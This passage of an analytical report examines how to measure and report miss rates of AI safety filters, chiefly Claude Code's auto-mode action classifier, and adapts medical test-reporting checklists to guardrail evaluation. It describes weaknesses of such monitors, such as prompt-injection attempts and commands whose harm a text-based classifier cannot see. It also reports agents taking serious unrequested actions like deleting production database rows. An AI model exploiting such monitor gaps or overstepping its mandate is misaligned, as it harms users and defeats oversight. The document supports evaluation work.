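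Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, and says the attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The miss rate on real traffic could still be higher than 7%. The attacks are hard to catch because they were built to find the classifier's weaknesses, but open malice can also be easier to recognise than a helpful agent going slightly too far. In March the classifier did much better on synthetic leaks than on real mistakes.

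Apollo Research calls the exercise a pilot for working out its methods, and its account contains no miss rates or sample sizes. Apollo does raise the question of when a guard should block an action, which would affect any count of misses. An agent may write a dangerous change into a file and run it an hour later, and the guard could block either step. If the guard blocks only the second step, an evaluator who expects a block when the agent writes the change will count a miss, while one who checks only whether the change ran will not.

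### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's August announcement also includes evidence from real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review in May and June 2026, limited to accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, meant a severity score of 7 or more out of 10. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

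Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of dangerous actions, so neither is a miss rate. Suppose there were 1,000 flagged auto-mode sessions, so that 24 contained serious harm, and count one dangerous action per session. If the guard blocked a serious action in another 76 sessions, it missed 24 of 100, or 24%. If it blocked one in another 376, it missed 24 of 400, or 6%. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of sessions or blocked actions.

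Even the comparison between the two modes depends on how the pipeline chooses sessions. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 of them, the two modes would be equally safe. The pipeline might flag all 63 in each mode but flag 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto sessions, because in auto mode it also reacts to dangerous attempts that the classifier blocked. The harm rates among flagged sessions would then be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode. Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag, so this is only a possibility, and a different trigger could hide a real advantage of auto mode.

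Users also choose their mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so users who follow that advice put the work most likely to cause serious harm in the manual group. But auto-mode sessions can run longer without interruption, which leaves more room for something to go wrong.

The grading model can miss more of the harm in auto-mode sessions than in manual ones. Most of the harm in an auto-mode session comes from actions that the classifier approved. If the grader makes similar mistakes, because it is a related model or follows similar rules, it will tend to approve those actions again. It would detect more of the harm in manual sessions, which the classifier didn't screen first. The grader also has to decide whether a user explicitly asked for an action, which is close to the judgement that caused most of the classifier's misses in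 March.

The comparison shows that serious misses happen in real use, provided the grader was right about at least some of the sessions. The gap between the two modes appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, so it doesn't depend on the threshold for serious harm. If people re-read these sessions and a random sample of those the pipeline didn't flag, they could count real misses without relying on an employee to have noticed them at the time.

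### Two tests that measure something else

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile text in web pages and other sources could take over the agent. With auto mode on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, which is less than one in 720. The guard had almost nothing left to stop, so its perfect score is very weak evidence of a low miss rate.

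*Shall We Approve?* measures the share of tasks that ended in harm. It tested auto mode alongside five other existing systems on 682 tasks that were likely to go wrong, and 14.8% to 21.2% of them ended in harm, depending on the system. A task can end without harm because the agent never tries anything dangerous, so these rates can be far below the miss rate. The study also ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, instead of the Claude model it normally uses.

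The same study's second benchmark shows a limit of the guard. In each task, an agent runs an ordinary command such as `make clean`, which should delete temporary files. In half of the tasks, the project's own code makes the command delete something important, but the request and the command are identical to those in the harmless half. A classifier that judges a command by its text therefore can't tell the two halves apart. Under each of the six existing systems, at least 35% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. None of the six miss rates in the table measures this kind of danger separately.

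### Which figures can be compared

Most of the valid comparisons are within a single study. The same classifier missed 17% of real overeager actions and 5.7% of synthetic leaks, so it handled the synthetic leaks better. Hardening reduced the miss rate on Apollo Research's attacks from 12% to 7%. The 11% can be compared with the testers' miss rate of 86%. Between studies, the most comparable figures are Yang and colleagues' 54% and Ji and colleagues' 70% for the classifier alone.

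We can learn little about which miss rate is right by comparing the 17% with the 81%, because many of AmPermBench's unsafe actions break only unstated limits, whereas a person in the session objected to at least some of Anthropic's 52 actions.

One study could connect all these figures by running the guard from a single version of Claude Code several times on every existing set: the 52 real actions, the synthetic leaks, the planted commands, Apollo Research's attacks and the AmPermBench actions. Any remaining differences would come from the actions and their labels, not from changes in the guard. The study would also need a random sample of actions from ordinary sessions, including edits and other actions that skip the classifier. People would label these without seeing the guard's verdicts, recording separately whether each action could do serious damage and whether the user had authorised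 it.

Reviewing the random sample takes the most work, but the classifier's two stages offer a way to reduce it. According to the March figures, the second stage clears about 8% of ordinary actions and about 10% of dangerous ones after the first stage has flagged them. The first stage passes another 91.5% of ordinary actions and about 7% of dangerous ones. An action cleared by the second stage is therefore about 18 times as likely to be dangerous as one passed by the first, so reviewers should sample the cleared actions much more heavily. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, they would read about 780 cleared actions for each miss they found, compared with about 14,000 actions passed by the first stage.

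This would give a miss rate for real traffic that we could compare with the same guard's miss rate on each of the older sets. For example, if the guard missed 10% of the 52 actions in the curated set but 25% of the dangerous actions in the random sample, we would know that the curated set was too easy, and roughly by how much.

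## Reporting a miss rate so that others can check and compare it

Several of auto mode's miss rates are hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't report a count, a version number or how it chose the actions. Studies of medical tests often leave out the same details, and since 2003 medical researchers have used checklists to try to prevent this.

### The medical checklists

STARD, the checklist for studies of test accuracy, has 30 items in the 2015 version by Bossuyt and colleagues. Nine of them concern the reference standard or how authors count results against it, and all nine would be useful for safety filters:

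| Item | What authors should report | Why it matters for a safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10b | The reference standard, in enough detail to repeat it | Any second review of the labels belongs here |
| 11 | Why they chose that standard, if there were others | The developer may have picked an LLM judge only because it was cheap |
| 12b | Its cut-offs, and whether they fixed them in advance | The choice of cut-off can change measured recall, as it did for Qwen Guard |
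| 13b | Whether those applying it knew the test's results | Visible verdicts can sway labellers |
| 15 | How they handled indeterminate results | Leaving out borderline items usually flatters the filter |
| 16 | How they handled missing data | LLM judges may refuse the most harmful items |
| 19 | A diagram of how participants moved through the study | It shows how many items dropped out, and where |
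| 23 | A table of test results against the standard | Readers can recalculate recall |
| 24 | Accuracy estimates with their precision | A miss rate may depend on a handful of items |

None of the 30 items specifically covers labels that reviewers changed after the test produced its results. A developer who used discrepant resolution with blind reviewers could truthfully write under item 13b that nobody saw the filter's verdicts. Readers would notice the problem only if the developer also made clear under item 10b which cases the reviewers re-read.

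QUADAS-2, a tool for judging the risk of bias in published studies, is better for catching this. One of its questions is whether all patients received the same reference standard. For FAR.AI's audit of its evaluator, the answer is no, because only the disputed responses got a second review. The University of Bristol now recommends QUADAS-3, a newer version published in February 2026, in which users judge each estimate separately instead of the study as a whole. That suits FAR.AI's audit, which gives one miss rate based on uncorrected labels and another based on selectively corrected ones.

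STARD-AI, a 2025 extension, adds items for studies of AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* lists dataset provenance, annotation procedures and external evaluation among the checklist's concerns. A good account of provenance would show, for example, whether a classifier had decided which items people labelled. But the checklist is long and has no detailed instructions for authors, according to *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*.

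Checklists seem to have improved reporting only slightly. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which studies reported an average of 1.4 more of the 25 items on the first STARD checklist after it appeared (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2). Some of that gain might have happened without the checklist. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound, which reported an average of 19.7 of the 2015 version's 30 items. Only five mentioned in their methods that they followed STARD.

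A checklist can help readers notice bias in a study, but it can't remove it. A reporting form for safety filters should therefore be short and favour counts that readers can check with arithmetic over descriptions they have to trust.

### Counts, unclear results and agreement

The FDA recommends stating how many patients the researchers planned to test and how many they tested, analysed and left out. It also recommends reporting each rate as a fraction and a percentage, such as 490/500 and 98.0%, with a 95% confidence interval.

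When a test can give an equivocal result, the FDA suggests calculating accuracy twice, once with those results counted as positive and once as negative. Harsh and colleagues did this for Qwen Guard, which labels some prompts "controversial". Its recall was 84% when these counted as unsafe, which ranked it first among the 14 filters, and 47% when they counted as safe, which ranked it tenth.

Positive percent agreement, the FDA's term for recall measured against imperfect labels, depends on prevalence as well as the test. In one of the FDA's examples, quadrupling the number of healthy patients lowers the positive agreement between two tests from 90.9% to 76.8%, although neither test has changed. Positive agreement therefore isn't comparable between filters tested on different datasets, even if the labellers were equally good.

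The FDA also discourages reporting overall agreement alone. In another example, two new tests each agree with an older one on 552 of 572 patients, or 96.5%. One detects 40 of the 41 patients who were positive on the older test, while the other detects only 40 of 59.

### A reporting form, filled in

The form below combines this advice with entries on relabelling, which STARD lacks. It describes an invented filter that screens the prompts users send to a chatbot.

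| Item | Entry | Reason for asking |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and unit | Harm policy 4.1, dated 2 March, with rulings on 60 borderline examples. Each prompt is one item. | A different policy or unit changes what counts as a miss. |
| Filter and threshold | Version 2.3, one run per prompt. Threshold of 0.50, chosen on other data. | A threshold tuned on the test set makes the filter look too good. |
| Training overlap | A search of the training data found no copies of the test prompts. | Filters tend to do better on items they trained on. |
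| Selection | 10,040 prompts, drawn at random from 2 million in one week. | The miss rate applies only to traffic like this. |
| Missing verdicts | 40 prompts (25 refusals, 15 timeouts), of which 12 were harmful. | Leaving them out can hide misses. |
| First-pass labels | One trained annotator per prompt, who saw only the prompt and the policy. | Visible verdicts can influence labels. |
| Prompts re-read | All 270 disputed prompts, all 240 that filter and label both called harmful, a random 949 of the 9,490 that both called harmless, and the 40 without verdicts. | Shared misses can turn up only among the agreed cases. |
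| Adjudication | Two outside experts labelled all 1,499 separately, in random order, without seeing verdicts or earlier labels. A third settled their 110 disagreements (kappa 0.78). | Readers can judge how reliable and how independent the final labels are. |
| Counts and changes | In the next table. | Readers can recalculate the rates and see whom the changes favoured. |
| Miss rate | 70/344 = 20%, with a 95% interval from 13% to 33%. | A percentage alone hides how few misses it rests on. |
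| False-alarm rate | 126/9,656 = 1.3%. | Any filter can miss less by flagging more. |
| Range for shared misses | 29% if the experts recognised only half of the shared misses. | Experts overlook things too. |
| Release | A code for each prompt, with all its labels and the verdict, but no text. | Others can repeat the calculations. |

These are the counts for the 10,000 prompts that received a verdict:

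| Filter | First-pass label | Prompts | Re-read | Labels changed | Harmful after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Harmful | 240 | 240 | 6 | 234 |
| Flags | Harmless | 160 | 160 | 40 | 40 |
| Lets through | Harmful | 110 | 110 | 80 | 30 |
| Lets through | Harmless | 9,490 | 949 | 4 | About 40 |

The first-pass labels give a miss rate of 110/350, or 31%. After the review there are 234 + 40 = 274 catches and 30 known misses. Scaling up the 4 shared misses in the random tenth gives about 40 in total, so the estimated miss rate is (30 + 40)/344, or 20%. The number of shared misses could plausibly be from 11 to 102, which gives the 13% and 33%. The interval for the whole week's traffic would be slightly wider. If the 12 harmful prompts without verdicts count as misses, the rate is 82/356, or 23%. If they count as flagged, it is 70/356, or 20%.

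### Spotting an inflated figure

Suppose the same developer had re-read only the 270 disputed prompts and announced a miss rate of 30/310, or 9.7%, "after expert adjudication". The form's list of re-read prompts would then include no agreed cases.

A reader without the form could still work this out from the fractions. Between 110/350 and 30/310, misses fall by 80 and catches rise by 40, from 240 to 280, so all 120 changes favour the filter. The full review also removed 6 catches and found 4 new misses in the sample, which count against the filter.

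The reader can then calculate how many shared misses would cancel the improvement. If *T* catches and *M* misses remain after relabelling, and the miss rate was *r* before it, the number is

(*r*(*T* + *M*) − *M*) / (1 − *r*).

Here that is about 98, or 1% of the 9,490 agreed harmless prompts. Just 37 shared misses among those prompts would double the announced miss rate of 9.7%. If the developer can't explain why even 37 are unlikely, the 9.7% is at best a lower limit.

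### Comparing two filters

A fair comparison runs both filters on the same items, against labels frozen beforehand. Using the same items also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose filter A catches 400 of 500 harmful items and filter B catches 380. If these were two separate sets of 500, the four-point difference would have a 95% interval from about −1 to 9 points, and chance could explain it. Now suppose the items are the same, and both filters catch 370 of them, A alone catches 30 and B alone catches 10. The interval shrinks to between 1.5 and 6.5 points. By McNemar's test, which uses only the 40 items on which the filters differ, two equally good filters would produce a split at least this uneven only about once in 450 tries.

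*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) used paired statistics to compare two prompts for medical chatbots. Among 1,200 pairs of answers, an LLM judge found 348 unsafe only with the standard prompt and 52 unsafe only with the new one, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But when a second judge from another company labeled the answers, the estimated improvement fell from 24.7 percentage points to 13.1. Paired statistics can show that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't correct errors in a judge's labels.

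The filters being compared should also have similar false-alarm rates. In Harsh and colleagues' ranking by recall, Qwen Guard leads Nemotron Safety by 84% to 77%, but the published precision figures imply false-alarm rates of 46% and 31%, so the ranking doesn't show which filter would catch more at the same false-alarm rate. Qwen Guard's other setting, which counts controversial prompts as safe, does allow one matched comparison. With that setting, Qwen Guard catches 47% of unsafe prompts with a false-alarm rate of about 7%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard catches 25% at about the same false-alarm rate, so Qwen Guard is clearly better by these labels.

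An evaluator can usually give filters the same false-alarm rate by setting each threshold so that the filter flags, say, 2% of a separate set of harmless items. If the thresholds are fixed, the evaluator can instead weight the two errors by how serious they are. *Safety-Flag*, a 2026 benchmark by Hu, does this with a score that is lower for better filters. It multiplies the false-alarm rate by the share of harmless items, multiplies the miss rate by the share of harmful items and by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and adds the two results. The language model OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of harmful items and flags 10% of harmless ones, while Qwen2.5-32B misses 9% and flags 19%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, OLMo scores better when 1% of items are harmful (0.15 against 0.19), and Qwen scores better when 10% are (0.25 against 0.63).

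### Relabelling one filter's disputes

Correcting the labels can ruin a comparison if only one filter's disputes get a second look. Suppose there are 480 harmful items, and filters A and B each catch 360 of them, a recall of 75%. The first-pass labels mark 400 of the 480 as harmful, of which each filter catches 300. Of the 80 that the labels overlooked, both filters flag 45, A alone flags 15, B alone flags 15, and neither flags 5. A perfect reviewer then corrects some of the labels:

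| Labels used | Items labelled harmful | Filter A's recall | Filter B's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass labels | 400 | 300 (75.0%) | 300 (75.0%) |
| After review of A's disputes only | 460 | 360 (78.3%) | 345 (75.0%) |
| After review of both filters' disputes | 475 | 360 (75.8%) | 360 (75.8%) |
| The truth | 480 | 360 (75.0%) | 360 (75.0%) |

Reviewing only A's disputes gives A a lead of more than three points over B, an equally good filter, because the reviewer finds the 15 overlooked items that only A flagged but never sees the 15 that only B flagged. CourtGuard had the same kind of advantage in its audit.

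Reviewing both filters' disputes removes the advantage, though both scores are still slightly too high because nobody has looked at the last 5 items. This review also puts filters added later at a disadvantage. An equally good filter C would catch about 75% of the 475, less than A and B, because the reviewer never looked for items that only C flags. Reviewing a weighted random sample of the items on which all the filters and the label agree corrects both problems, as long as the reviewer also checks C's disputes when C is added.

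### What evaluators publish now

Filter evaluations from 2025 and 2026 differ widely in how much a reader can check. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, compares filters that include some of NVIDIA's own. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers the two gpt-oss-safeguard models.

| Evaluation | Test items | Errors reported | Check on the labels | Individual verdicts |
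|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu | About 1,400 | Miss rate and false-alarm rate | Two LLM judges relabelled 150 items | Released, with item IDs |
| Harsh and colleagues | 79,331 | Recall and precision | Five cut-offs for the toxicity score | No release mentioned |
| Artificial Analysis | 7,232 | Recall and specificity | None mentioned | No release mentioned |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Accuracy and F1 only | None mentioned | No release mentioned |

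Hu's benchmark is the easiest to check because anyone can use the released verdicts to run a paired test between two filters, or rescore them with corrected labels. The label check also avoids the bias of discrepant resolution, because Hu took 25 items from each of six datasets regardless of whether any filter disputed them. The two LLM judges agreed closely with the existing labels (kappa of 0.89 and 0.87), but they may share mistakes with the filters. The even mix of harmful and harmless items also isn't typical of real traffic.

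OpenAI's report doesn't give a miss rate for its filters, and readers can't calculate one. The larger model's F1 of 79.3% on ToxicChat is consistent with any recall from 66% to 100%, depending on precision.

Artificial Analysis ran every filter on the same prompts and published the instructions it gave each one, so others can at least repeat the test. Publishing the instructions matters because small changes to them can change the results. When Hu swapped the letters standing for "flag" and "do not flag", two of the four models tested went from mostly missing harm to mostly raising false alarms, or the reverse, on some datasets.

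Readers could also use individual verdicts to resolve some unclear results in Harsh and colleagues' paper. Its charts imply a false-alarm rate of about 21% for gpt-oss-safeguard, but its tables imply 7%. (Qwen Guard wins the matched comparison either way.) The paper also excludes outputs that were errors, without saying how many. It reports 98.60% recall for a filter called GuardReasoner on 154 unsafe prompts. No whole number out of 154 gives that percentage, but 141 out of 143 does. If the other 11 prompts produced errors, counting them as misses would lower recall to 91.6%.

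Afrasyab's study shows that checklists made for medicine can work for LLM judges. It follows the applicable principles of STARD-AI and includes a completed checklist. Three physicians rated answers without seeing the judges' labels. The selection of the first two sets of answers depended on those labels, and the sets contained too few unsafe answers to estimate the main judge's recall. Afrasyab therefore added 72 answers from situations where unsafe answers were likely, chosen without using any judge's label. The main judge caught every answer the physicians considered unsafe, but passed only 55% of those they considered safe.

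Discrepant resolution can easily become part of routine operations. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) describe how Meta checks LLM judges that grade customer-service chatbots. A judge and a human reviewer independently label each sampled conversation. If they agree, that label is final. If they disagree, another reviewer decides after reading both labels and the judge's reasoning. Scoring the judge against these final labels would inflate its accuracy.

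Luo and Gao score the judge against separately audited labels. In the first audit, the judge's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate was −0.02 for detecting the chatbot's own failures, which is no better than chance. Judges had by then been in use for over a year. Much later, the human reviewers' labels matched the audit's completely. Luo and Gao sensibly conclude that the reviewers' accuracy could no longer be measured, not that it was perfect.

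### Objections to disclosure

To complete the full form in the filled-in example, each expert reads 1,499 prompts, which takes about 25 hours at a minute per prompt. Rarer harms would need far more reading. A developer without that much expert time has a good reason to report an uncertain miss rate, but not to leave out the counts. They can still publish the first-pass table, call the result positive agreement, and list the outcome of any disputed cases separately. They can also calculate how many shared misses would double the miss rate, which takes a few minutes and no extra labels.

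Real traffic is often private. Afrasyab considered using hospital records from the MIMIC database, but nobody may send data derived from it to outside companies' models, so the study used public cases. Developers have similar obligations to their users. But the counts in the form contain no user text, and a developer can merge categories small enough that a count might identify someone. An outside auditor can read the prompts on the developer's own computers and publish only the counts. Before running the filter, the developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the labels, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The auditor can later use it to confirm that the labels did not change.

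Attackers could learn from a list of missed items. Hu acknowledges that the benchmark could help someone find a filter that is weak on a particular harm, but points out that the models and datasets are already public. Hu also releases item IDs and labels without the text, which people have to get from the original datasets under those datasets' licences. For a private filter, even IDs are risky if they can be matched to public prompts, because anyone could look up the prompts the filter missed. Replacing the IDs with random codes avoids this. A trusted third party could also hold the prompts, run several companies' filters on them, and publish four counts for each pair of filters: the harmful items that both caught, only the first caught, only the second caught, and neither caught. Those counts are enough for a paired test and would be of little use to an attacker. Keeping the prompts private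 also prevents developers from training on them.

If a harm has no agreed definition, its miss rate still has a meaning under a named policy, and the developer can show how much the rate depends on contested cases. Suppose three labellers all call 200 items harmful, and the filter misses 20 of these. The labellers split two to one in favour of "harmful" on another 100, and the filter misses 50. The combined miss rate is 70/300, or 23%, but the filter misses 10% of the clear cases and half of the contested ones. If the developer publishes all three labels for each item, a reader who thinks the contested items are harmless can use the 10% figure.
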